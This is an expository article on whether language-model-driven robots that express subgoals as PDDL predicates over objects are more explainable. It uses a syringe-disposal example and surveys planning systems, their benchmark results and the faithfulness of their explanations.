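# Robot subgoals written as predicates over objects, and whether they make language-model-driven robots more explainable

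## Subgoals, predicates and what counts as an explanation

A robot that carries out a task with several steps needs intermediate aims, which engineers call subgoals. A subgoal can be an English phrase, a picture of how the scene should look, or a position for the robot's hand. It can also be a short logical statement about particular objects. A hospital robot disposing of a used syringe might have the subgoal in(syringe, bin), which is true only when the syringe is in the bin. In some research systems, a large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, turns a person's instruction into such statements. A conventional program then searches for actions that would make the statements true, and another program uses camera images to check whether the statements have become true.

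Supporters of such robots often also claim that they are easier to explain than robots whose decisions come from a neural network alone. Sado, Loo and colleagues (2021) give the usual argument in *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots*. A neural network without symbols that people can interpret is a black box, they write, whereas a robot that reasons in symbols can keep a log of its beliefs and goals, so producing an explanation mostly means picking the right entries from the log. The argument has some force, but "easier to explain" can mean several things, and a robot may be easier to explain in one sense and not in others.

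### Predicates, states and actions

A predicate names a property of an object or a relation between objects. The x and y in on(x, y) are empty slots, so the expression is neither true nor false. Filling the slots with particular objects produces a grounded predicate, such as on(syringe, tray), which is either true or false in any given scene. In *PDDL-ART*, Kamale and Berenson (2026) call the unfilled version "lifted" and give every slot a type, so that open(x) can accept a bin but not a syringe.

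Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, a doctoral dissertation from Brown University, treats a grounded predicate as a function. Its input is the full physical state of the robot and its surroundings, with every joint angle and object position, and its output is true or false. The symbolic state is the set of grounded predicates that come out true:

s = {p ∈ P : p(ξ) = 1}

Here ξ is the physical state and P is the finite list of grounded predicates in the robot's vocabulary. The symbolic state leaves out most physical detail. For example, on(syringe, tray) is true wherever the syringe lies on the tray and whichever way its needle points, so all of those scenes share one symbolic state. Leaving out these differences makes planning manageable, and it does no harm as long as they don't matter to the task.

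The robot has only camera images and other sensor readings, not ξ itself. A predicate classifier (a program or a neural network) uses these readings to estimate which grounded predicates are true. Any grounded predicate missing from the set counts as false. Quartey points out that this convention is convenient for the search program but a poor guide to perception. If the camera misses a second syringe on the tray, the symbolic state describes a tray with one syringe, and the robot plans as if the other were not there.

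An action model specifies what each action requires and what it changes. Suppose a nurse tells a one-handed robot to dispose of a used syringe that lies on a tray beside a closed sharps bin, the rigid container that hospitals use for needles. Six predicates (on, in, open, closed, holding and handempty) and five actions are enough for the job.

| Action | Must hold before | Becomes true | Becomes false |
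|---|---|---|---|
| *open* the bin | closed(bin), handempty | open(bin) | closed(bin) |
| *close* the bin | open(bin), handempty | closed(bin) | open(bin) |
| *pick* the syringe from the tray | on(syringe, tray), handempty | holding(syringe) | on(syringe, tray), handempty |
| *put-down* the syringe on the tray | holding(syringe) | on(syringe, tray), handempty | holding(syringe) |
| *place-in*: the syringe into the bin | holding(syringe), open(bin) | in(syringe, bin), handempty | holding(syringe) |

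(The word "open" does double duty. In italics it is something the robot does, and in open(bin) it is something that is so of the bin.)

The entries in the second column are the action's preconditions and those in the last two its effects. Write Pre(a), Add(a) and Del(a) for the three sets that belong to an action a. The action applies in a state s when all its preconditions are in the state, Pre(a) ⊆ s, and it leads to the new state

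s′ = (s ∖ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a)

Applying an action removes from the state what the action makes false, adds what it makes true, and leaves everything else as it was. The scheme dates from 1971, when Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson built the planning program STRIPS. In its basic form, a precondition can require that something be true but not that something be false, so the lid needs two predicates, open and closed. The notation doesn't prevent a faulty classifier from reporting that the lid is open and closed at once.

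The nurse's request becomes a goal in which in(syringe, bin) and closed(bin) must both be true. A symbolic planner is a program that searches the action model for a sequence of actions leading from the starting state to the goal. The shortest sequence has four steps.

| Step | Symbolic state afterwards | Subgoal reached |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | on(syringe, tray), closed(bin), handempty | |
| *open* | on(syringe, tray), open(bin), handempty | open(bin) |
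| *pick* | holding(syringe), open(bin) | |
| *place-in* | in(syringe, bin), open(bin), handempty | in(syringe, bin) |
| *close* | in(syringe, bin), closed(bin), handempty | closed(bin) |

The robot must open the bin before picking up the syringe. Otherwise it would be holding the syringe in front of a closed bin, and the only action available would be *put-down*.

A subgoal is a set of grounded predicates that the robot aims to make true on the way to its final goal. In this plan, each set contains one predicate. Subgoals describe results rather than movements, so if a passing nurse lifts the lid, the subgoal open(bin) is met and the robot can skip a step. Their order also matters. The last subgoal, closed(bin), is already true at the start, but the robot has to open the bin and then close it again. A program that checked off subgoals in any order would count closed(bin) as done before the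 robot had moved.

Researchers usually write all this down in the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL, which has been the standard notation since 1998. Kamale and Berenson describe its two parts. The *domain* holds what is true of the task in general: the types of object, the predicates and the actions. The *problem* holds the particular case: which objects there are, which grounded predicates hold at the start, and the goal. In PDDL the action *place-in* looks like this:

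```
(:action place-in
  :parameters (?x - sharp ?b - bin)
  :precondition (and (holding ?x) (open ?b))
  :effect (and (in ?x ?b) (handempty)
               (not (holding ?x))))
```

Because the slots are still empty, the same lines work for any sharp and any bin. A new task with three syringes and a scalpel needs a new problem file but no change to the domain file. The planner reads both files and returns either a valid plan or a report of failure. Quartey stresses that "valid" means only that the plan is correct relative to the objects, predicates and action models in the files, which together make up the symbolic world model. A valid plan doesn't guarantee that the lid will open when the robot pulls on it.

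### Robots without a required symbolic step

Many robots do without any of this. A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and puts out movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, survey 89 works from the field and its surroundings, dating from December 2022 to October 2026, and give the general form as a policy

π(A | I, ℓ, q)

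where I stands for the images, ℓ for the words of the instruction, q for the robot's readings of its own joints, and A for a chunk of the next several movements. The term came in with RT-2, a model that expressed robot movements as text tokens, so that a network with training on web images and text could produce them in the same way as words.

If told to throw away the syringe, such a robot may do just what the planner's robot does, opening the lid first. But nothing in the formula corresponds to open(bin). The network's internal activity probably carries some trace of the lid's position, since the robot's movements have to suit the lid. The design doesn't require that trace to exist, though, and no other program reads it, checks it, or stops the arm when it is wrong.

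Many current systems fall between the two. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) contrasts "flat" models, in which one network goes from instruction to movement, with hierarchical ones, in which a planning model directs a movement model. Kadam and Parsa describe the hierarchical case as two policies in sequence. The upper policy produces an intermediate result from the images and the instruction, and the lower policy produces movements from that result, the images and the joint readings. The intermediate result can be an English phrase such as "open the bin", a path drawn across the camera image, or a picture of the desired scene. In what the survey calls dual-system designs, the upper network passes on only numbers that people can't read. Some single networks generate a subtask in words before they produce movements.

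If z is a set of grounded predicates used by a symbolic planner or checker, the robot is a neuro-symbolic system, which combines neural networks for language and perception with symbolic states, rules or planning. The boundary is not sharp on this side either, because the action *pick* may be a learned neural policy that the planner calls like any other action. Quartey trains movement skills that also continuously predict which predicates will hold as the movement unfolds.

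Both camps use neural networks, but they differ in whether the robot's decisions must be expressed in statements that a person or another program can read. Quartey sorts earlier systems by what the learned model outputs (motor commands, a choice of skill, program code or a formal task description) and observes that the type of output determines which decisions can be examined separately.

The words "have to" matter in that formulation because a robot can produce a readable plan that barely affects its movements. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) describes a test on a hierarchical model whose upper half plans waypoints for the arm. With the images, instruction and random noise held constant, erasing the target endpoint from the plan changed the movements only 0.6% as much as a single fresh draw of the noise would. It would therefore have been a mistake to read that plan as the reason for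 the movements.

### Inspecting, following and explaining

A robot is transparent to the extent that someone can inspect its workings, and interpretable to the extent that a person can follow them. An explanation, by contrast, is an answer to a question someone has.

A system can be open to inspection and still be too large for a person to follow. The syringe domain has only six symbolic states that the robot can reach from the start, so a person can step through it by hand. In a hospital ward with thirty objects, on(x, y) alone has 870 groundings if the types rule none of them out. All of them can be inspected, but no nurse will read them. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) argues that although rule lists and decision trees have a reputation for clarity, a sufficiently unwieldy rule list can be less transparent than a compact neural network. In Lipton's strictest sense,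 a model is transparent if a person could take the inputs and work through every calculation to the output in reasonable time. In a looser sense, each part only needs to have an intuitive meaning. The ward's predicates would pass the looser test and fail the strict one. A vision-language-action model fails both. Most recent ones have three to seven billion parameters, by Kadam and Parsa's count, so looking at the weights is of little help even where they are public.

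Researchers define explainability and interpretability differently, which makes claims about "explainable robots" hard to compare. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, uses transparency for "what happened", explainability for "how" and interpretability for "why". *Joint Action Language Modelling for Transparent Policy Execution* (2025) uses explainability for the "why". *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (2025) defines interpretability more technically, as the display of a model's inner workings, and explainability as the robot's ability to communicate its reasons. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026), by Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, compares several current definitions and finds none that applies universally. It proposes defining an explanation as information that contributes to a person's understanding of something,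 in a given context and with a given goal.

That definition makes explanation depend on the listener, and the social sciences support doing so. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) drew on a survey of more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller takes an explanation to be an answer to a why-question, and reports that such questions are nearly always contrastive. People ask, for example, why the robot opened the bin *instead of* picking up the syringe that was lying in plain view. They want only the one or two causes that bear on that contrast, not the complete chain.

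A "why" question can also be about either a cause or a purpose, a distinction Miller borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who calls the two "how come?" and "what for?". Planets are round because of physics and for no purpose, while ball bearings are round because someone needed them to be. *Explainable Autonomous Robots* (Sakai and Nagai, 2021) applies this distinction to a household robot that a user has sent for a cold fizzy drink and that heads for the pantry instead of the refrigerator. "Your younger brother drank it this morning" answers "how come?", and "So that you can have a cold one when you go out later" answers "what for?". The robot has to work out which answer the person wants. The same is true when someone asks the syringe robot why it opened the bin. It can reply that the bin was closed, which is an entry in the symbolic state, or that it needed to put the syringe in,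 which comes from the preconditions of *place-in*.

### Three tests

An explanation of a robot's decision can be faithful to the decision, true of the world, and useful to the person who hears it, but having one of these properties doesn't guarantee the others.

A faithful explanation reports the factors that actually produced the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They regard a plausible but unfaithful explanation as possibly the worst case, and their example is a judge who believes that a program's stated reasons for predicting reoffending are its real ones. They also warn that a claim that a design is "inherently interpretable" needs the same testing as an explanation that another program supplies afterwards. The warning applies to robots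 with symbolic subgoals, because displaying open(bin) on a screen does not show that open(bin) played any part in what the robot's arm did.

An explanation can be faithful to the robot's decision but false about the scene. The researcher Camburu, quoted in *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), says that faithfulness should not be confused with giving the correct grounds for solving the task, which do not depend on how any model decides. Suppose the lid of the sharps bin is clear plastic, and the predicate classifier reports open(bin) when the bin is shut. The planner then drops the first step, opening the bin, and the robot picks up the syringe and pushes the needle against the lid. Asked why it did not open the bin, the robot answers that the bin was open. This answer is false, but it is faithful, because that entry in the symbolic state made the planner leave out the step.

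An explanation can also be false for other reasons. Quartey asks whether a robot understood what the user meant, whether its actions had their intended effects, and whether its internal picture of the world still matches reality. If the nurse meant the other syringe, "because you asked me to dispose of this one" is false even if every classifier works perfectly. If the lid latches only after a firm push, the robot may report closed(bin) based on its action model while the bin is still slightly open.

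The reverse case, an explanation that is true but unfaithful, is more typical of a purely neural robot. For example, a vision-language-action model might open the lid first because every demonstration in its training data began that way, and it would reach for the lid even if the bin were already open. A separate language model, given the video, might then write that the robot opened the bin first because the bin was closed and opening it takes a free hand. Both facts are correct, but neither influenced the decision, and a hospital that relied on the explanation would wrongly expect the robot not to reach for the lid when the bin is already open.

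How useful an explanation is depends on who hears it and what they need to do next. If a robot says "the bin was open" when the bin was closed, an engineer learns to check the classifier, but the same statement could get a nurse hurt. A printout of the full symbolic state and the preconditions of all five actions would be faithful, but even if it were also true, the nurse would learn nothing useful from it. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, also from NIST, note that detail can make an explanation more accurate but less accessible, while a short, clear explanation may leave out much of how the system works.

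An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that "explains" a text classifier by highlighting random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better at their task with this program, because the sensible-looking highlights go with the correct answers, but they would learn nothing from the highlights about how the classifier decides. So a study in which people work better with a robot's explanations does not show that the explanations are faithful.

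Phillips and colleagues draw similar distinctions. Their "explanation accuracy" is faithfulness, and their "meaningful" is close to usefulness. They separate both from "decision accuracy", which is whether the system's judgment was right. Decision accuracy is related to truth but differs from it, because a robot can do the right thing while describing the scene falsely, or the reverse. They count a wrong explanation as a bad explanation, whereas Leue and colleagues would rather make correctness part of the definition. The looser definition makes it easier to compare robots, because we can count how often their explanations fail and in what way.

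A nurse might ask why the robot went to the bin while the syringe still lay on the tray. The answer "The bin was closed, and I need an empty hand to open it" passes all three tests if the planner actually used that precondition to order the steps, the lid was shut, and the nurse was puzzled by the order of the steps. The same answer would not help a nurse who wanted to know why a used needle had been lying out since the morning, even though it would still be faithful and true.

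## How a language model's instruction becomes a subgoal the robot can check

Whether a precondition determines the order of a robot's steps depends on how engineers divide the work between the language model and the programs around it. In some robots, the language model translates the nurse's sentence into a goal but does no planning. In others, it also chooses the subgoals, or proposes every action subject to a veto. In still others, a neural network controls all the movement, and a small rule determines when it can go on to the next step.

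Developers of these systems mostly measured how often the robot finishes its task. Success rates show whether a design works, but they do not measure explainability, because a robot that drops a syringe can still leave a log that shows an engineer exactly why.

### The language model translates and a planner searches

The simplest division of labour dates from 2023. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *LLM+P*, started from the observation that GPT-4 was bad at planning and good at translation, and they treated PDDL as one more language to translate into. Their method goes like this:

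1. A human expert writes the domain file once, with its predicates and action models.
2. The language model receives an English description of the scene and the task, together with one worked example from the same domain, and writes the problem file.
3. A symbolic planner, Fast Downward, reads both files and searches for a plan.
4. The language model turns the plan back into English, or the robot carries it out.

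For the syringe, the part that matters in the model's output would be two lines:

```
(:init (on syringe tray) (closed bin) (handempty))
(:goal (and (in syringe bin) (closed bin)))
```

The planner handles those lines symbolically. A person can read the goal before the robot moves, and the choice and order of the actions follow from the two files. The step from the nurse's words to the two lines happens inside the network, so the files don't show why the model chose this bin or left out a second syringe. The network also translates the plan back into English, so the sentence a user reads could differ from the plan.

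Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4 with and without the planner on 20 tasks in each of seven domains from past planning competitions. The table gives the share of tasks with a correct plan, whether or not it was the shortest.

| Domain | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with planner |
|---|---|---|
| Barman (mixing cocktails) | 0% | 100% |
| Blocksworld (restacking blocks) | 30% | 90% |
| Floortile (painting a grid of tiles) | 0% | 0% |
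| Grippers (carrying objects between rooms) | 50% | 100% |
| Storage (moving crates with hoists) | 25% | 85% |
| Termes (building towers to climb on) | 0% | 20% |
| Tyreworld (changing a flat tyre) | 15% | 90% |

GPT-4 had the worked example in both columns. Without it, the combined system solved nothing. In one such attempt, GPT-4 invented a predicate, "empty", that was not in the domain file, and omitted the fact that the bottom block was on the table. Even with the example, most failures came from a faulty problem file. In Floortile, GPT-4 left out facts about which tiles adjoin each other, so the planner could find no route across the floor. This kind of failure is relatively easy to explain because the planner reports that it has no plan, and the file with the missing fact is a short text file.

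The group also tried the method on a real home robot, which had to take a mustard bottle to the pantry and throw away a soup can. GPT-4 alone sent the robot to the pantry first and then back for the can, for a travel cost of 31. With the planner, the robot carried the bottle with it to the can, which reduced the travel cost to 22.

### What is left of the case for a planner

Some language models can now plan by themselves, so Liu and colleagues' answer to whether they could, "Not at all", is out of date. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new tasks in eight competition domains and tested both language models and planners on them. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best planner, Scorpion Maidu, which had won a track of the 2023 competition, solved 234. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 205, one more than LAMA, the planner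 Liu and colleagues used when the search for a shortest plan ran out of time. The older GPT-3.5 solved none and GPT-4.1 solved 20.

Familiar words help the models, but the best one can plan without them. When Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name in the files with a random string, which makes no difference to a planner, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 tasks, while GPT-5 fell to 152. The results also vary a good deal by domain. Gemini solved 44 of 45 tasks about making and serving sandwiches, where the best planner solved 31, but only 16 of 45 about planetary rovers, where LAMA solved 34.

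Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, found much weaker planning than Corrêa and colleagues did. Asked for a list of actions in a logistics domain, GPT-5.2 succeeded on 42.3% of tasks and Claude 4.6 on 56.1%. Llama 3.1, a far smaller model with 8 billion parameters, reached 78.0% after the group trained it to write problem files for the Fast Downward planner. On 600 block-stacking tasks with disguised names, GPT-5.2 succeeded on 6.2%, Claude 4.6 on 60.5% and Llama 3.1 on 87.3%. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours Llama, because the planner did the searching for it. Their results may also differ from those of Corrêa and colleagues partly because the latter gave their models a complete set of PDDL files and a checklist of common pitfalls.

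Even in the more favourable result, only the search was neural. The predicates, action models, starting state and goal were all still symbolic. Corrêa and colleagues also ran every plan through VAL, a validator that steps through a plan and tests each action's preconditions. They needed it because a language model's plans aren't guaranteed to be valid. A robot could use a validator in the same way to ensure its plans are valid, but it would still have no guarantee that the model will find a plan when one exists.

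Planners still use far less computing power and energy. Those in the experiment ran on a single processor core and typically finished within seconds, whereas the language models needed clusters of graphics processors and orders of magnitude more energy. This difference matters for a robot that has to plan again whenever someone moves the tray.

Explanation also suffers, though more subtly, when a language model writes the plan. A validator can confirm that open(bin) was true before *place-in*, but not that the model added the opening step *because* of that precondition, since the model might have been imitating similar plans from its training data. A planner works only from the preconditions and effects, so the reasons for the order of its steps are in the files. A separate planner is therefore still worth giving a robot because it needs less computation and its plans can be traced, but no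 longer because language models can't plan.

Dropping the action model as well as the planner leaves less for a program to check. In *Lang2Manip* (Ud Din, Rosell and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 writes a list of *pick*, *place*, *move* and *push* actions in a fixed format, with no PDDL domain behind it. A person can read the list, but no program can test it against preconditions, because nobody has written any. If the list left out opening the sharps bin, the error might not be detected until another program tried to compute a path for the arm.

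### The language model chooses the subgoals

The time a planner needs can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. In *Fast and Accurate Task Planning using Neuro-Symbolic Language Models*, Kwon, Kim and Kim (2024) use a language model to divide the problem into subgoals. GPT-4o writes the problem file from a camera image and the user's request, then produces a sequence of subgoals in the same notation. When the task is to reverse a stack of three blocks, the first subgoal is that clear(b1), clear(b2) and clear(b3) are all true, meaning that nothing rests on any of the blocks. The system plans for each subgoal separately, starting from the state in which the previous plan ended.

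Kwon and colleagues tried two ways of planning for a subgoal. The first gives the subgoal to the planner Fast Downward. In the second, GPT-4o drafts several plans, a program cuts each one off at the first action whose preconditions fail, and a tree search looks through the remaining actions for a sequence that reaches the subgoal.

They tested both on cocktail mixing, block stacking and a task in which four robots carry balls between rooms, with 30 problems at each level of difficulty. GPT-4o alone had a success rate near zero on the larger problems. Fast Downward alone solved everything, but its planning time grew exponentially. With the language model's subgoals, it still solved everything and took much less time. The version with drafted plans had average success rates of 98.5%, 92.6% and 88.2% in the three domains, but without subgoals its success rate also fell towards zero on hard problems.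 These problems were already written in PDDL, so the figures don't include mistakes in translating a request. In the robot demonstrations, GPT-4o had to describe the scene from an image, and objects that hid one another led to faulty problem files.

In *Bootstrapping Object-Level Planning with Large Language Models*, Paulius, Agostini and colleagues at Brown University use a language model that neither reads nor writes PDDL. They compare its knowledge to a recipe, which describes what should happen to the ingredients but not where things are in the cook's kitchen. ChatGPT first writes a few instructions in English, then lists each object's state before and after each instruction. For example, the first red block goes from "on table" to "on second red block". An ordinary program converts these changes into PDDL subgoals, and Fast Downward finds the robot actions that achieve them.

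A simulated robot arm used the method to build towers, spell words by stacking lettered blocks, and sort blocks into piles. Paulius and colleagues compared the method with their own versions of LLM+P and DELTA, an earlier system in which the language model writes the PDDL subgoals itself.

| Method | Towers | Spelling | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object-level plan, then planner | 76% | 62% | 77% |
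| DELTA | 60% | 50% | 54% |
| LLM+P | 34% | 46% | 37% |
| ChatGPT lists the actions | 34% | 16% | 23% |

The simulator supplied the exact position of every block, so these figures exclude perception errors. Paulius and colleagues attribute the low spelling scores to the language model, which sometimes stacked the letters in the wrong order or in reverse. Such a plan is valid for the subgoals it was given, but the robot still misspells the word.

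In both systems people can inspect the subgoals, and also the actions wherever a planner chose them. The subgoals and their order come from the network, and a poor order can add unnecessary actions. Suppose the language model gives the syringe robot holding(syringe) as its first subgoal, followed by open(bin), in(syringe, bin) and closed(bin). The robot picks up the syringe, but it needs an empty hand to open the bin. It puts the syringe down, opens the bin, picks the syringe up again, drops it in and closes the lid. That takes six actions instead of four and handles a used needle twice, even though each segment is a shortest plan for its own subgoal. The preconditions of *open* explain why the robot put the syringe down. The log's only explanation for picking it up so early is the first subgoal, and the reasons for that subgoal are in the network.

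To understand the predicates, a person also has to know the order of their arguments. In the notation that Paulius and colleagues use, (on block_1 block_2) means that block 2 is on top of block 1. This is the reverse of the usual convention, so someone who didn't know it would get the order of every stack backwards.

### The language model may only choose actions that can work

In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), by Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues, the action model intervenes while the language model is writing. A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Albinhassan and colleagues set some of those probabilities to zero:

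p′(v | s, u) ∝ p(v | u) · 1[u followed by v begins an applicable action]

Here, s is the symbolic state, u is the part of the action the model has written so far, and v is a candidate for the next token. The bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. After each complete action, a program updates s and recomputes which actions apply.

At the start of the syringe task only *open* and *pick* apply, so the model cannot write *place-in*, however likely it would otherwise be. It can write *pick*, but then the only action allowed is *put-down*, which returns the robot to its starting state. A model that always took the most likely permitted token could repeat these two actions indefinitely without breaking a rule. So Albinhassan and colleagues add a tree search, which tries many continuations and scores them with standard estimates of the distance to the goal.

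They tested the two additions separately and together on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. With a 27-billion-parameter model from the Qwen3.5 family, the robot completed 15.4% of tasks with neither addition, 32.3% with the restriction alone, 29.2% with the search alone, and 95.5% with both. On the easier tasks of VirtualHome, another household simulator, it completed 98.5% with the restriction alone.

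The robot has to find objects before it can plan. A vision-language model chooses where to look, and a relation such as inside(apple, fridge) enters the symbolic state only if several viewpoints or a successful interaction support it. With models of 4 to 27 billion parameters, the whole system completed 94.5% to 99.5% of 200 VirtualHome tasks and 90.3% to 97.8% of 134 ALFWorld tasks. When the 27-billion-parameter model chose each action directly from the camera image, it completed 62.5% of the VirtualHome tasks and 26.9% of the ALFWorld tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, used the same way, completed 91.0% and 50.8%. Most of the full system's failures began with an object it never saw, such as a fork that blended into a tabletop.

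In these tests, a fixed program rather than a language model derived the goal from the benchmark's symbolic annotation, so the success rates apply only when the request is translated perfectly.

The design gives exact answers about what the robot *could not* do. If someone asks, "Why didn't you put the syringe straight into the bin?", the list of unmet preconditions is a complete answer. The design cannot fully explain why the robot chose one permitted action over another. That choice combines the model's probabilities with the search's scores, and although a program can log all these numbers, the model's probabilities come without reasons.

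Byrd, Rivera and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems*, apply the check after the language model has proposed an action. The model first writes a goal in PDDL. At every step, a symbolic planner searches for a plan that reaches this goal, based on what the robot has found so far. If it finds one, the robot follows it. If not, the language model proposes the next action and a program checks the action's preconditions. If any aren't met, the planner looks for extra actions that would meet them.

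When GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini proposed actions, the check found unmet preconditions in about a quarter of the proposals on the text version of ALFWorld, and in about a third on 16 harder tasks that Byrd and colleagues wrote. The full system raised GPT-4o's success from 61.9% to 98.5% on ALFWorld and from 31.2% to 93.8% on the harder tasks. With the full system, a four-legged Spot robot with an arm completed all ten of its real-world tasks, compared with five using the language model alone and three using the planner alone. The robot comparison is only suggestive because there was one attempt per task.

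Byrd and colleagues also counted which component chose each action, and this count is more useful for explanation than the success rates. On ALFWorld, the planner chose about 80% of the actions. On the harder tasks, which included cooking an egg with no "cook" action available, it chose between 2% and 6%. The language model chose nearly two thirds, and most of the rest were inserted to satisfy a precondition. The Spot robot fell in between, with the language model choosing 49% of its actions. The same robot can therefore have a symbolic reason for most of its actions in one setting but only a minority in another. To explain an action honestly, it would first have to establish which component chose it.

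### A symbolic plan around a neural policy

In the systems described so far, the language model plans or helps to plan, and separate skills move the arm. *NS-VLA* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts with a vision-language-action model and adds a symbolic plan. A fixed grammar, with no neural network, splits the instruction into steps built on seven verbs: pick, place, open, close, turn on, turn off and push. An instruction to put a black bowl in a drawer and close the drawer becomes three steps. The vision-language-action model receives the full instruction and the current step in words, and produces the movements.

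A pointer tracks the current step. It advances to the next step when the current one has lasted a minimum time, a small neural classifier rates it as more likely complete than not, and a rule about the gripper is satisfied. For *pick*, the rule requires that the gripper was last commanded to close and that its fingers are still some distance apart, which suggests something is between them. For *place*, the gripper must have held something during the step and then opened. Opening, closing, pushing and switching have no gripper rule, so only the minimum time and the classifier's rating apply.

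The rule makes the pointer much more reliable. In simulation, 68.2% of the pointer's advances coincided with real progress or preceded it by no more than three short bursts of movement, compared with 23.2% when Zhu and colleagues removed the rule. But the rule uses only the gripper's state, and none of the robot's checks corresponds to in(syringe, bin). A robot that picked up a pen instead of the syringe would satisfy the rule, as would one that dropped the syringe on the floor beside the bin. The rule also can't detect that a lid has failed to open. In these cases the robot relies entirely on the classifier.

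Zhu and colleagues trained the system on only five demonstrations per task, which keeps all the success rates low. On LIBERO, a standard set of simulated manipulation tasks, it completed 76.5%, while the same vision-language-action model without the additions completed 71.2%. On LIBERO's long tasks, the system completed 42.0% and the model alone 29.3%, with large differences between training runs. The system also did better on a version of LIBERO with altered lighting, camera angles and wording (51.8% against 45.4%) and across 100 trials with a real arm (60% against 40%).

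Two results suggest caution about treating the plan as the reason for the robot's movements. When Zhu and colleagues switched off the parser and the pointer in the finished system, success on the long tasks fell only from 40.6% to 38.0%, so most of the gain had come from how they trained the network. They also tested the drawer task with an unusually worded request to close the drawer. The grammar missed that request and produced a plan with only two steps, pick and place, but the robot still completed the whole task, including closing the drawer. Zhu and colleagues count this as robustness, which is fair as far as completing the task goes, but the plan contained no step that would explain why the robot closed the drawer.

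### Errors in translation

The designs hand different decisions to different components:

| System | Writes the goal | Chooses the subgoals or steps | Chooses the actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | language model | planner | planner |
| Kwon and colleagues | language model | language model | planner, or tree search over the language model's drafts |
| Paulius and colleagues | language model | language model | planner |
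| Albinhassan and colleagues | fixed program | none | language model with tree search |
| Byrd and colleagues | language model | none | planner if it finds a plan, otherwise language model |
| Zhu and colleagues | none in predicates | fixed grammar | neural policy |

In most of them the language model writes the goal and the later checks take that goal as given, so how often the model gets the goal wrong has to be measured separately. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, asked employees of a software company to write 90 goals in ordinary English for eight planning domains, some from competitions and some modelled on video games. More than half of the goals came from people who had never used PDDL and had not seen the domain files. The available predicates could express 45 of the goals. For the rest, the right response was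 to decline and say why.

Six models from 2025 responded correctly 92% to 96% of the time, with Gemini 2.5 Flash the most accurate and GPT-4.1 the least. Only one of the 540 responses contained invalid PDDL. The most common error, with 18 cases and more than half of all errors, was writing a goal for a request that the predicates could not express. For example, suppose the nurse asks the robot to put the syringe in the bin without waking the patient. The six predicates of the syringe domain cannot describe noise. A model that responds with in(syringe, bin) drops half of the request without flagging the omission, and the resulting plan will still look correct.

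In another nine errors, the model did the opposite and declined a goal it could have expressed. By subtraction, about five of the 270 responses to expressible requests were valid PDDL but meant the wrong thing. That rate, about two per cent, is low for testing video games but high for handling needles, though it would be rash to apply it to nursing, since the models are no longer the newest and nurses ask for different things. Balyo and colleagues also counted any refusal of an inexpressible goal as correct without checking the model's reason, so the test doesn't show whether those reasons were good.

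Writing the whole problem file is harder than writing the goal alone. Jiang and colleagues tested small models on a thousand problems, using English descriptions generated from templates. Before training on examples, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters wrote a file that a parser could read for 76.3% of the problems, and the planner could solve only 9.7% of those readable files. After training, 85.7% of the files were readable, and the planner could solve 80.1% of those. A typical faulty file listed the truck, the package and the destination but omitted the road between two of the places.

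Jiang and colleagues also feed the planner's error messages back to the model, which then gets up to five attempts to fix the file. This works well for the missing road. However, the loop stops as soon as the planner can solve the problem, and a solvable problem isn't always the one the user described. The model could also make the problem solvable by changing the destination to somewhere the truck can already reach. Its instructions are to preserve the meaning of the task, but the planner can't check whether the model did so.

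### The wrong bin

Suppose an open-topped general-waste bin stands next to the sharps bin, and the nurse says, "Could you throw that syringe away?" The language model writes in(syringe, general-waste).

The line is correct PDDL. The object general-waste has the type bin, so the action *place-in* applies to it. The planner returns a two-step plan, *pick* and *place-in*, which is two steps shorter than the right plan because this bin has no lid. A validator approves the plan, a restriction to applicable actions blocks no tokens, and a repair loop never starts because nothing has failed. The plan reaches the goal, which is what all of these programs test.

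But the mistake appears in a line of text before the arm moves. A screen beside the bed could show the goal and wait for the nurse to confirm it. Busy people confirm things without reading them, so it would be safer to add a rule that rejects any plan in which an object of type sharp ends up in general-waste. The engineer could also give sharps bins their own type and let *in* accept no other container for a sharp, so that the parser would refuse the goal. None of these measures would reveal why the model wrote general-waste. Perhaps "throw away" occurs mostly alongside ordinary rubbish in its training data, but the symbolic state doesn't record that. If the same request had gone to a vision-language-action model with no symbolic step, the first sign of the mistake might have been the arm swinging towards the wrong bin with the needle in its gripper.

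## What can be explained from a symbolic plan, and what cannot

A robot on its way to the wrong bin can still give a correct reason for every step, because the steps follow from the goal and the action models. In *Explainable Planning*, Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017) argue that this makes planning a good basis for explanation. They write that most planners make each choice by a fixed, repeatable rule, and that the action models contain only facts about what actions do, with no hints about how to solve the task. When someone asks about a step, a program can look up the preconditions and effects the planner used, without needing a second model to guess why the planner chose that step.

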